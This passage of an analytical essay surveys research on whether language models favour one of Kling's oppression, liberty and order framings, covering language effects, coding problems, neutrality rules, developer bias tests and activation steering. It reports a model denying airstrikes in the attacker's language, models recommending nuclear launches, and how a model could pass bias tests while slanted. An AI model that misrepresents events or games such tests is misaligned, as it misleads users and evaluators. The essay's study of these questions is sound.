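An older experiment relates more closely to these moral frames. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. Its estimates averaged 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The model also denied the airstrike or described a different event far more often in the attacker's language. It gave 50 such answers in Hebrew and 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish and none in Kurdish.

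Steinert and Kazenwadel then asked what had happened in each strike and examined the wording of the answers. The word "terrorist" appeared more than six times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic, which suggests that the Hebrew answers used more order language. The Arabic answers referred to killed children six times as often as the Hebrew answers did, and mentioned the United Nations 13 times, while the Hebrew answers never mentioned it. Much of this Arabic wording is humanitarian or legal, so it would be wrong to count it all as oppression language. The use of "terrorist" differed by only 8% between Turkish and Kurdish.

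Steinert and Kazenwadel first ran their test on GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete. They repeated it with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict and found the same pattern, but nobody appears to have run it on a current model.

Vocabulary also varied by language on abortion, a domestic political issue. Notes from Poland (2025) describes an experiment in which Christina Walker and Joan Timoneda had GPT-3.5 respond to prompts such as "A woman who has an abortion is". Liberal responses were 23% more likely in Swedish than in Polish, with English in between. Swedish responses included the liberty language "in control of her body and health". Polish responses included "murderer" and "a criminal", which fit the order axis only loosely, since people can condemn abortion out of concern for a victim.

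Verdicts may depend on language more than the reasoning behind them does. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to 13 open models in six languages and analysed one Qwen model's explanations. That model mostly weighed consequences in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, but relied more on duties in Hindi. These results slightly support the idea that a model's default axis could stay the same across languages even where its verdicts change. The support is slight because a model can weigh consequences on different axes, such as what a siege does to an oppressed people or what lifting it would do to public order.

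*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) examines how models frame topics in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. Four models wrote about 440,000 headlines on 11 topics, including blasphemy laws and religious minorities, and GPT-3.5 sorted the headlines into 15 general frames such as morality, economics and cultural identity. On the death penalty, Claude and Gemini relied on the morality frame, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek favoured the policy frame. None of the 15 frames matches any of Kling's axes, and every prompt told the model which side to take, so the headlines provide little evidence about the models' defaults.

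Nadeem and colleagues also gave 13 models a translated political questionnaire. They report that GPT models moved from the libertarian left in English to the authoritarian left in Pakistani languages. But they describe the Sindhi answers as consistently libertarian-left in one place and as shifting towards the authoritarian right in another. "Authoritarian" on this questionnaire also differs from Kling's order axis.

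The prompt's language can affect which group a model assigns to a role such as aggressor or neighbour. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models, in 17 languages, to translate an English recipe into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without saying which language that was. The models seldom refused, and to translate they had to infer who the other party was. All eight translated into Russian for some requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, and into Arabic for some in Hebrew.

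Russian was the most common foreign choice for almost every combination of model and term, and the terms included "neighbour", so these choices are not necessarily accusations. The prompt also supplied the moral word, so the experiment shows whom a model associates with that word, not which moral language it would use unprompted.

### Why would the language matter?

The simplest explanation is that models learn from different texts in each language. Translation could also be responsible if the Russian prompt differs slightly in meaning from the English one. Or a model may infer from the language who the user is and adapt its answer. Three changes to an experiment like Smirnov's would help separate these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

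| Change | Different source texts | Translation | Guess about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second translator rewords the Russian prompt | Little effect | The answer changes | Little effect |
| An English prompt mentions that the user lives in Moscow | Little effect | Little effect | The answer becomes more like the Russian one |
| An English prompt asks the model to reason in Russian | The answer becomes more like the Russian one | Little effect | Little effect |

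*Clash of Languages* includes a partial version of the first test. Swapping near-synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, more than half as much as changing the language did (0.284). Changing the model moved it by 0.085. Small differences in wording don't seem to explain the whole effect of language, but the study used only one translation into each language, so this result isn't conclusive.

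Farid and colleagues reduced the problem by including dilemmas that speakers of each language had judged themselves. Models matched the human judgements far better in English (0.75, where 1 is a perfect match) than in Hindi (0.32). This also fits poorly with the idea that models adapt to their users, because a model that adapted well should match Hindi speakers in Hindi about as well as it matches English speakers in English. The models may adapt to Hindi speakers inaccurately, or they may just be worse at Hindi.

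Evidence from the second test is thin. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues showed that a description of the user changes a model's stance in English, which makes adaptation plausible. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that assigning political identities changes the measured differences between languages. But language is a poor guide to a person's loyalties. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, so a model that infers loyalty from language could give a Russian speaker in Kharkiv an answer meant for someone in Moscow.

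*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports something like the third test, with Japanese. Models advised a nuclear-armed country on whether to strike a defenceless opponent. In contested scenarios, Claude Sonnet recommended a launch 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. The rate was 37% when the prompt was in English but included an instruction to reason in Japanese. Moral phrases such as "millions of lives" appeared in the Japanese reasoning, although the prompt contained nothing like them.

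Translation of the scenario can't explain that drop, because the scenario stayed in English. The drop is consistent with the idea that reasoning in Japanese draws on different source texts, perhaps Japanese writing about nuclear weapons. But the instruction to reason in Japanese might also have suggested that the user was Japanese. Five other models showed no language effect, but they recommended a launch in nearly every condition, which left little room for one. A study of the axes should record the language in which a model reasons as well as the language of the prompt.

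Source texts could differ between languages. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, and Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposite positions on Crimea. Chatbots that search the web may also have this problem when they look for sources. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), state-controlled media received 16.7% of AI systems' citations to a country's own news outlets when the question was in the country's language, and 6.0% when it was in English.

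Tracing an answer to its sources is harder. Farid and colleagues matched phrases from one model's answers with its training documents and found that the documents were mostly in the same language as the answer. This is weak evidence that those documents shaped the answers, because a Spanish phrase will nearly always match a Spanish document, wherever the reasoning came from. The death tolls in Steinert and Kazenwadel's experiment are also hard to explain as copying, because GPT-3.5's Arabic figures were well above those in Arabic news reports of the same strikes. The model may have confused those strikes with deadlier and more famous ones.

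Pretraining data also doesn't seem to explain why models favour some countries over others. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small models before and after post-training by asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably. Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training and favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from their developer's country.

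Five of the seven post-trained models favoured China more when prompted in Chinese than in English, which could easily be chance. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the prompt was in French, but it mostly failed to give a usable answer in English, so the comparison is shaky. Bladon and Bent also concede that the models may have had preferences before post-training that a forced choice didn't bring out. Their results suggest that post-training can create a lean towards a country and that the prompt's language sometimes strengthens it.

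### Do the axes mean the same thing elsewhere?

None of these experiments could settle the question about axes if the codes changed meaning between languages. Kling designed his axes for present-day Americans, and their key words have different histories elsewhere. European empires justified colonial rule as a civilizing mission, so an appeal to civilization may sound like the oppressor's language in a former colony. "Limited sovereignty", the phrase from Smirnov's Russian answer, is also a name for the doctrine under which the Soviet Union claimed a right to intervene in its allies' affairs, but an English reader could take it for a term from constitutional law.

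Nadeem and colleagues describe an Urdu answer that drew on a traditional principle of justice in religious language. The analysis misread it as support for violence. They acknowledge that their questionnaire comes from Western political thought and may miss structures such as Islamic jurisprudence or tribal governance. Kling's axes have the same limitation. If a model's Urdu answers seldom use the liberty axis, the model may be avoiding it, or Urdu writers may express the same complaint in terms of honour or religious duty.

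Back-translation is the usual first check on a translation. One translator translates the English instructions into Urdu, another translates the Urdu back into English without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the two English versions. Farid and colleagues used this method to translate a dictionary of moral words. Back-translation catches obvious errors, but it can't show that a word has the same political associations in both languages.

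Some researchers translate the model's answers instead. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers wrote prompts in the languages of both parties to a dispute, such as Turkish and Greek for the Aegean islands, then translated the answers into English and had a model label their stance. This makes the labelling uniform and cheap, but if the translation software replaces a loaded word with a bland one, the frame is lost before the answer is labelled. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), which measures how Wikipedia's language editions portray the sides in battles, includes a check for this kind of distortion. People validated the scores in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, with untranslated English text as the baseline.

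Native speakers avoid the problem by coding the original text. Lim and Röttger had two trained annotators label texts in each language, and agreement was almost the same in English and Chinese (0.77 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But two groups can each agree among themselves and still apply different standards, so it helps if some coders are bilingual and label texts in both languages.

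Researchers could also develop the categories within each language. For example, Urdu speakers who haven't been told about Kling's axes could sort Urdu articles about a conflict by the kind of moral argument they contain and name the groups themselves. Some groups might match Kling's axes. A study should keep the others as separate categories, even if English has no good name for them.

Researchers then need to test whether a code means the same thing in both languages, which statisticians call measurement invariance. One way is to have coders label the English and Hindi versions of passages that bilingual readers consider equivalent. Suppose the coders find order language in 40 of 100 English passages but in only 28 of the matching Hindi ones. If they then find order language in 40% of a model's English answers and 28% of its Hindi answers, the difference may come entirely from the coding.

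Each language also needs its own baseline, because a model might describe Kashmir in terms of oppression far more often in Urdu than in Hindi and still match the newspapers in each language.

### One word on three axes

Translation can change which axis a coder chooses. The Urdu word *azadi* means freedom, and protesters in Indian-controlled Kashmir have long used it as a slogan. An Urdu-speaking coder who reads "The people of the valley want azadi" as a demand to end Indian rule would probably choose the oppression axis, because the complaint is about one people ruling another. A coder who reads the translation "The people of the valley want freedom" could easily choose liberty. If the translator writes "independence", the coder may see only a claim about legal status and choose no axis.

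Back-translation would not reveal the problem, because "freedom" translates back into Urdu as *azadi*. Context doesn't always settle the meaning either, since some protesters may mean freedom from curfews and checkpoints as much as freedom from India.

Suppose a model's Urdu account of Kashmir contains ten sentences with a moral frame. Four are about *azadi*. Of the other six, three use the order axis, two the oppression axis and one the liberty axis.

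| How coders treat *azadi* | Oppression share | Liberty share | Order share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An end to rule by another people | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| "Freedom" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "Independence", with no axis | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The same Urdu answer appears to use the oppression, liberty or order frame, depending on how someone translates *azadi*. Coders should therefore work from the Urdu, leave *azadi* untranslated in their notes and judge its meaning from context each time.

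## Can a description be neutral among the three axes?

A model that picked an axis at random for every dispute would have no default, but hardly anyone would call it neutral. Neutrality could mean at least four things: avoiding moral language, giving each axis equal space, attributing each frame to the people who hold it, or using whichever axis the facts best support. These rules often conflict, so a description that is neutral under one may look slanted under another.

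The Louisiana case in the essay Kling published is an example. On April 29, 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the state's second majority-Black congressional district was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander, meaning the state had relied too heavily on race in drawing it. The state had drawn the district after a lawsuit under the Voting Rights Act, the 1965 law against racial discrimination in voting. The sample descriptions below are invented.

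### Four rules and one ruling

A model that avoids moral language might write:

"The Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's second majority-Black congressional district by six votes to three. The state had drawn the district after a lawsuit under the Voting Rights Act. The ruling will make such lawsuits harder to win."

Success is measured by moral load, which is 0 in this passage. But the passage doesn't explain why the ruling angered some people and pleased others, and plain facts can favour a side without raising the moral load. If the model adds that about a third of Louisiana's residents are Black, and that before 2024 they were a majority in only one of its six districts, that helps the ruling's critics. If it adds instead that the second majority-Black district ran diagonally across the state from Baton Rouge to Shreveport, that helps the ruling's supporters.

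Under the equal-space rule, each axis gets a third of the moral language:

"The ruling weakens a protection that Black voters won after generations of exclusion. It stops officials from assigning citizens to districts by race. It defends the rule of law, without which politics sinks into a fight between tribes."

The axis shares are 0.33 each, which is a perfect score. But the order sentence is forced, because the conservative in the essay never mentions civilization or barbarism. A model that must always give the three axes equal space will sometimes have to write an argument that nobody has made. Sentence counts also don't measure how persuasive each sentence is, which matters a good deal when frames compete.

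The attribution rule produces something close to the essay's own treatment of the case:

"Progressives say the ruling takes representation away from a marginalized group. Conservatives say it upholds colour-blind law. Libertarians say governments shouldn't design districts by race at all."

A researcher would measure the proportion of axis-coded sentences that the model attributes to someone, which in this passage is all of them. The passage doesn't say whether any of the three claims is true or how many people hold each. A model could also quote ten progressives and one conservative and still get full marks on this measure. Giving each camp one sentence doesn't give each axis equal space either. A coder who can't tell whether "colour-blind law" belongs to liberty or order would split it between them, which makes the shares 0.33 for oppression, 0.50 for liberty and 0.17 for order.

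The best-fit rule is the hardest to apply. A description might treat Louisiana's long exclusion of Black voters as the most important fact about the case and use the oppression axis, or it might give that place to the state's assignment of voters to a district by race and use the liberty axis. Both facts are true, so choosing between them requires a judgement about which matters more, and the two camps disagree about roughly that.

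The closest thing to a test of whether a description fits a conflict is to compare it with the ratings of a politically balanced panel. If the panel divided 100 points into 50 for oppression, 40 for liberty and 10 for order, a description with shares of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 would match it. But even a balanced panel can be wrong. Any panel of white Americans in 1850 would have seen less oppression in slavery than a panel would today.

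| Rule | Sign of success | What the description leaves out | How it can succeed and still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid moral language | Moral load near 0 | Why people care about the dispute | The choice of facts favours one side |
| Equal space | Axis shares of about a third each | How well each axis fits | One axis gets a feeble or contrived argument |
| Attribution | Every axis-coded sentence has a named holder | Which claims are true | The choice of speakers favours one side |
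| Best fit | Axis shares close to a balanced panel's | Readings that few panelists favour | The panel shares a mistake |

A model can follow both the attribution rule and the rule against moral language if the second applies only to the model's own assertions, because it can then report other people's moral language without adding its own. The equal-space and best-fit rules agree only where the panel thinks all three axes fit about equally well. If a description avoids moral language altogether, its axis shares are undefined, because they become zero divided by zero. A study that reported only one of these measures would therefore build one idea of neutrality into its result.

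### How developers test for neutrality

Developers have published standards that mix several of these rules. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to represent several perspectives where people lack empirical or moral consensus. The consensus condition resembles the best-fit rule, because it presumably means Claude doesn't have to present a sympathetic case for slavery. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is closer to the attribution rule. It counts an answer as biased if the model presents political opinions as its own instead of as other people's views.

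Anthropic tests models with paired prompts, which make the same kind of request from opposing political positions. One pair, for example, concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. There are 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three criteria:

- whether both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported, which Anthropic calls even-handedness
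- whether an answer acknowledges the opposing view
- whether the model refuses

On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The models acknowledged the other side much less often. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most, in 46% of its answers, and Llama 4 did so in 31%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%.

The small gaps between the top scores mean little, because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts) but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, so its score partly measures how well it follows that instruction.

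An Anthropic model graded its own answers and its competitors', so it could have favoured Claude. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for people in a similar exercise. This makes favouritism a less likely explanation of the scores, but two graders can also miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked.

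Later Claude models score even higher on this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from humorous stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user. Scores this high leave little room for the test to distinguish future models.

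OpenAI instead used about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. In one charged conservative question, the user says the country "is being invaded" and asks why the army isn't securing the border. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason.

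Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote did not score 0. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions had more effect than conservative ones. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, where the results are most relevant to a default.

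OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers to real users, including recipes and computer code, show any political bias. If one answer in a thousand were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that a tenth of the political answers were biased. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because people seldom ask slanted political questions.

### How a model could pass both tests on one axis

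Consider another invented answer about the Louisiana ruling:

"Civil rights groups say the ruling silences Black voters, whom Louisiana kept from the polls for generations. The voters who sued say the state treated them as second-class citizens for the benefit of another race."

The model gives each side one sentence of about the same length and force, and attributes each to that side. Neither company's criteria offer an obvious reason to give the description a lower score. Yet both sentences are about a more powerful group mistreating a weaker one, so the oppression share is 1. The description doesn't address whether governments should sort voters at all, or what the case means for public trust in courts and elections.

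The same thing could happen with Anthropic's paired prompts. A model could write one essay for the ruling and one against it, both on the oppression axis, and the pair would count as even-handed if the essays were equally good. Most of the prompts also tell the model which position to argue or adopt, so they reveal little about how it describes an event when it isn't asked to take a side. Anthropic notes that a cruder test could miss subtle bias in word choice, and that very different measures of bias might give different results.

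OpenAI's method addresses the problem more directly. It includes neutral questions, and OpenAI says that one-sided framing can be a form of bias. But OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the major American parties and arranged its questions from liberal to conservative, so a grader looking for those two sides may not notice that the libertarian reading is missing. One of Anthropic's goals in training Claude, that people should be able to identify it as "neither" conservative nor liberal, has a similar gap. A model could meet that standard by describing everything as a contest between the individual and the state.

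The neutral questions can also supply a frame. One of OpenAI's is about the border's role in "security, humanitarian concerns, and economic interests". Security is fairly close to the order axis, and the other two topics belong to none of the axes. A model that answered the question exactly as asked would have no reason to mention oppression or coercion.

Nobody appears to have checked how often models pass these tests while staying on one axis. Either company could check this cheaply by having coders label its existing answers. A model could also fail the tests without having a default axis, for example by refusing to write jokes about one party.

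### Would each side accept the account?

Anthropic also wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test, meaning it should describe each side's views in ways that side would "recognize and support". This is a better test of whether a model can use all three moral languages, because the people who use each language judge how well the model describes their views.

Kling has come closest to demonstrating this. He asked Claude, which already had his course material, for slides for a talk on *The Three Languages of Politics*. Claude asked about the audience, and Kling said they were bright, engaged students. He was happy with the 18 slides Claude produced. Claude then turned them into the essay that begins with the Louisiana ruling, and Kling called it "uncanny" how well Claude had captured the points he would have made.

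So a model can write in all three languages when asked to. This isn't evidence of its default, because Kling supplied both the theory and the request. The essay's summary of the case, which comes before the three readings, is slightly more informative. It describes the ruling as "effectively gutting" part of the Voting Rights Act, though a few lines later the essay sets aside the question of who was right. A supporter of the ruling would be unlikely to choose "gutting". But this is one word in one essay, it doesn't clearly belong to any axis, and Claude could have picked it up from news reports.

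Kling's approval also doesn't show that the essay would pass the ideological Turing test, because he was judging whether it matched his own theory. The progressive reading says that the ruling "empowers the oppressors", which a coder could easily assign to the oppression axis but which sounds like someone else's idea of a progressive. A real progressive might well talk about representation and fair maps and never use the word "oppressor". The conservative reading is more convincing because it barely uses the order axis. A model that uses each axis as heavily as possible could therefore score well with a coder but fail to convince the people it is imitating.

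A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Progressives, conservatives and libertarians would each write short accounts of a dispute, and a model would write the same number in each of the three languages. Judges from each camp would then see one real account and one imitation from their own side and guess which is real. If they guess correctly about half the time, the model passes. In a weaker version, the judges would just say whether they accept the model's account of their view. The two tests could give different results, because people often accept a summary they would never have written themselves.

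Neither version would include populists unless the researchers recruited some. One reader of Kling's post suggested that a libertarian surrounded by progressives on campus might learn to imitate them, but that few people there could pass for any kind of populist. Language models could also struggle to imitate populists if educated people wrote most of their training text.

A test of neutrality would show all three camps the same description and ask each camp whether the description is fair to its view and which way it leans. Harrison (2025) describes a similar study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. If this were only the hostile media effect, in which partisans see neutral coverage as biased against their side, Democrats should have seen a slant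 to the right. The two parties' agreement suggests that the slant was in the answers, though participants were judging political lean and might not agree about moral language.

### Changing the default with instructions

The same study found that many models can be prompted to take a more neutral stance, and that more users trust the result. Other experiments have tried moral instructions, arguments and second drafts, but none measured the axes, so any conclusions about a default axis can only be inferred from them.

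Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, gave 12 models a moral profile and then had them take the Political Compass. Each profile was a set of answers to a moral questionnaire that endorsed or rejected one value, and the prompt presented these answers as a description of the model's own moral orientation. The Political Compass uses responses to 62 political statements to place people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. The table shows the average difference in scores between profiles that endorsed a value and profiles that rejected it.

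| Value | Economic scale (positive is right) | Social scale (positive is authoritarian) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 |
| Loyalty | +1.8 | +5.4 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +6.8 |
| Purity | +0.6 | +4.8 |

These shifts are large, but they compare two opposite instructions, so a model would usually move less from its ordinary position. The social shift for authority rose from 6.8 to 9.3 when the model had to act as a political strategist and choose the answer most likely to attract a voter with the same profile. Some of the effect may come from what models have learned about voters who care about authority. A model told to value authority would probably also use more order language about a riot, but Yuan and colleagues collected only multiple-choice answers. They also didn't test liberty as a value.

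Other stances hardly change. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, from January 2026, asked nine models 24 political questions directly and then in four other ways: adding an argument against the model's first answer, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the wording of the question, or translating it. The stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Translation changed stances most often. No technique changed any model's stance on two issues, the blockade of Qatar by its neighbours and whether Palestinians are oppressed.

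All nine models answered yes to "Are the Palestinians oppressed?", but the researchers chose the axis by asking that question, so the result is not strong evidence of an oppression default. A model could hold that view firmly and still describe the conflict in other terms when asked a more open question, for instance by writing mainly about checkpoints and permits (liberty) or about attacks that violate civilized norms (order).

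The techniques were also mild. The opposing arguments were about a sentence long, and none of the prompts told the model to adopt a different outlook. By contrast, in Salnikov and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-4o-mini to answer as a Chinese patriot made it choose the Chinese viewpoint nearly every time. The results therefore show that mild pressure doesn't change some stances, but a stronger prompt might.

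A third approach is to have the model reconsider its first draft. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, studied social stereotypes, which people can express in favourable or unfavourable terms. "Men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" convey much the same stereotype, but models may respond to them differently. Across eight small models, questions with negative wording produced about twice as much bias on average as questions with positive wording. The researchers call the gap framing disparity:

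framing disparity = bias with positive wording − bias with negative wording

On questions about disability, one small Llama model scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording, a disparity of −41.4. A score below zero means that the model's answers went against the stereotype. Averaging the two scores would have given 7.4 and made the model look only mildly biased.

To reduce the disparity, Lim and colleagues have the model consider the question with the opposite wording, write guidelines for a fair answer, and then revise its first answer. On a standard test of stereotypes, this cut the disparity by 92% and the overall bias by 93% on average.

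The method would be easy to adapt. A model could draft an account of the Louisiana ruling, restate it in the other two moral languages, note what the draft had left out and revise it. This probably wouldn't work nearly as well. In the stereotype test, the questions didn't contain enough information to answer, so "unknown" was always correct, and a model could improve its score just by becoming more cautious. A description of a war has no such correct answer. A more cautious model might only remove its moral language, which would satisfy the first of the four rules without helping it meet the other three.

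### Changing the default inside the model

Researchers can also intervene in a model's internal calculations. As a model reads a text, it represents what it has read so far as long lists of numbers called activations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looks for moral concepts in these numbers in 14 models, seven of which had been through post-training. To find a direction for authority, for example, the researchers recorded the activations for scenes in which someone violates authority and for comparison scenes, and subtracted one average from the other:

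v = mean(authority scenes) − mean(comparison scenes)

They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations h while the model answered a moral questionnaire:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should increase the model's endorsement of authority, and a negative α should reduce it. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved roughly in proportion to α. Pushing towards loyalty, authority and sanctity also made the models' answers about their own politics more conservative, as one would expect from research on people.

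The directions already existed in the models before post-training, so models apparently learn these moral distinctions from ordinary text. Post-training made the answers of Qwen models two to four times harder to shift, but those of Llama and Mistral models easier. It might therefore also change a model's default frame, though the experiment shows only that the moral directions change, not that models word their descriptions differently.

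The researchers also broke the directions down into narrower features. In one Llama model, care separated into features for physical suffering and emotional distress. The oppression axis might similarly consist of separate features for suffering, power and group identity. If so, a developer might be able to reduce how often a model casts groups as oppressors without making it disregard suffering.

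*Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* covers two frames that are more political, both from the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that people think of the nation as a family. In the strict father frame, strong authorities maintain order and discipline. In the nurturing parent frame, authorities care for people and help them grow. The strict father frame is fairly close to Kling's order axis, but the nurturing parent frame is closer to care than to the oppression axis.

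Models could write texts in both frames on request, but they were less reliable with the strict father. Annotators accepted 19 of 27 strict father texts and 24 of 27 nurturing parent texts. They rejected some of the strict father texts because the father was closer to a dictator, which is the same problem as the progressive who talks about "the oppressors". Smaller models had more trouble recognizing the frames. Llama 3 70B found the strict father in all 16 texts that had it, and also found the nurturing parent in five of them. The 8B version found the nurturing parent in 13 of the same 16 texts.

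The researchers then used 39 texts for each frame and 39 for comparison to look for the frames in a model's activations. They found individual dimensions that correlated strongly with each frame. But they didn't change those dimensions to see whether the model's writing changed, so the dimensions could track something that merely occurs alongside the frame, such as words about punishment.

Nobody appears to have looked for Kling's axes in the same way. A researcher could describe the same disputes in each of the three languages, calculate a direction for each language from the differences, and push a model along it while asking a neutral question, such as what the dispute over Kashmir is about. If pushing against the oppression direction lowered the oppression share of the answers, developers could change a default without rewriting prompts. The researcher would also have to check whether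 the model still answered factual questions accurately and took the same positions. In the experiment on moral foundations, the push that changed the models' values also changed their politics, so a developer who tried to balance a model's moral language might also change which side it takes.

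## Should a model aim for neutrality among the axes?

A developer who could balance a model's moral language would still have to decide whether to do so. That decision depends partly on what neutrality means, because most objections to neutrality apply to the equal-space rule and are much weaker against attribution.

### The case for neutrality

Few people choose a chatbot for its outlook, though they usually choose a newspaper columnist partly for that reason. The same chatbot answers progressives, conservatives, libertarians and people who fit none of these groups. If it describes every dispute on the oppression axis, a conservative who asks about a riot gets an account in an opponent's moral language, while a progressive gets one that feels like plain description and has no particular reason to look for another.

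Users can't correct for a frame they haven't noticed. In the experiment with deliberately slanted chatbots, nearly half of the users didn't notice the slant. A default axis is probably harder to notice, because the reader has to think of what the answer left out.

Readers of a slanted columnist can turn to others with different views, but the leading models take similar positions on many political issues. If they also share a default axis, switching chatbots won't help much. Reporters, officials and voters could all end up with the same reading of a war, and public debate could narrow without anyone intending it. This is only a prediction, because nobody has yet shown that the models share a default.

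Kling also distinguishes fast political thinking, which settles on a single axis, from slow political thinking, which looks at an issue from several angles. He borrowed the terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He thinks that people assume an issue is settled once they have framed it in their preferred way, and that they then explain away anyone who disagrees as indifferent to the evil they themselves care about most.

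His discussion of the 2008 financial crisis shows the benefit of slow thinking. Progressives blame banks that exploited weak borrowers. Conservatives blame lenders for abandoning traditional standards, often under pressure from government quotas, and many libertarians blame the central bank's interest rates. Each explanation fits poorly with some of the evidence. Many borrowers missed payments well before their adjustable rates changed, many of the riskiest loans came from firms that the quotas didn't cover, and mortgage rates stayed fairly stable while the central bank raised and lowered its own rate. Someone who had heard only one explanation might never think to check the others.

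But Kling prefers another libertarian explanation, that rules on bank capital were badly designed. He also says that people who listen to another political language need not "split differences or compromise". His argument therefore supports considering all three axes, but not necessarily giving them equal weight.

### When one axis fits better

Kling also holds that one frame sometimes describes a problem much better than the others, and his main example is the American civil rights movement. He writes that in the 1950s and early 1960s, the people fighting for Black Americans' voting rights, equal access to housing and an end to segregation had the right model. The economist Milton Friedman defended individuals' right to discriminate, and the conservative senator Barry Goldwater defended the states' right to pass segregation laws. Kling, a libertarian himself, thinks both were wrong. An account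 that gave each axis a third of its moral language would suggest that Friedman's worry was as central to the dispute as the exclusion of Black voters.

He gives two other examples. Stricter law enforcement and a stronger police presence appear to have had some success against urban crime, which made it less fashionable to explain crime solely by the "root causes" of oppression. Marijuana was long illegal because people thought it led to degeneracy, an order-axis concern, but the liberty axis has been gaining influence.

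These examples rely on different ideas of what it means for an axis to fit. The civil rights example is about who understood the wrong, the policing example is about which policy worked, and the marijuana example is mostly about which view is winning. Someone could accept that stricter policing reduced crime and still describe the way police treated Black neighbourhoods as oppression, because a policy's success doesn't determine who was harmed by it. Only the civil rights example clearly shows that giving the axes equal space can mislead, and most people now agree about that case.

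Current disputes are harder to match to an axis. In his early blog post, Kling gave an example for each axis of a case it fits badly. People who bought homes with no money down are not necessarily oppressed, Latin Americans who cross the border to work are probably more civilized than barbaric, and a water system run by an elected government need not count as coercion. His readers disagreed about these examples. One reported that his progressive friends never concede the point about borrowers, another called the border example a caricature of conservatives, and several libertarians said that government is always force. If readers of the same blog can't agree on where an axis stops fitting, a developer is unlikely to find a best fit that every camp accepts.

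### Does neutrality favour the stronger side?

Philosophers object more generally that neutrality doesn't exist. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) collects several arguments for this. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, so it isn't neutral towards people who reject them. A moderate position is still a position, and taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also technically difficult for models, because people with their own biases produce the training data and rate the answers, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

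The argument about moderate positions hardly applies to the axes, because they don't lie on a line with a midpoint. The argument that neutrality favors the stronger side is more serious. Suppose an army shells a town and a model reports both sides' claims without comment. The army can keep shelling whatever readers think, while the town may depend on outside sympathy.

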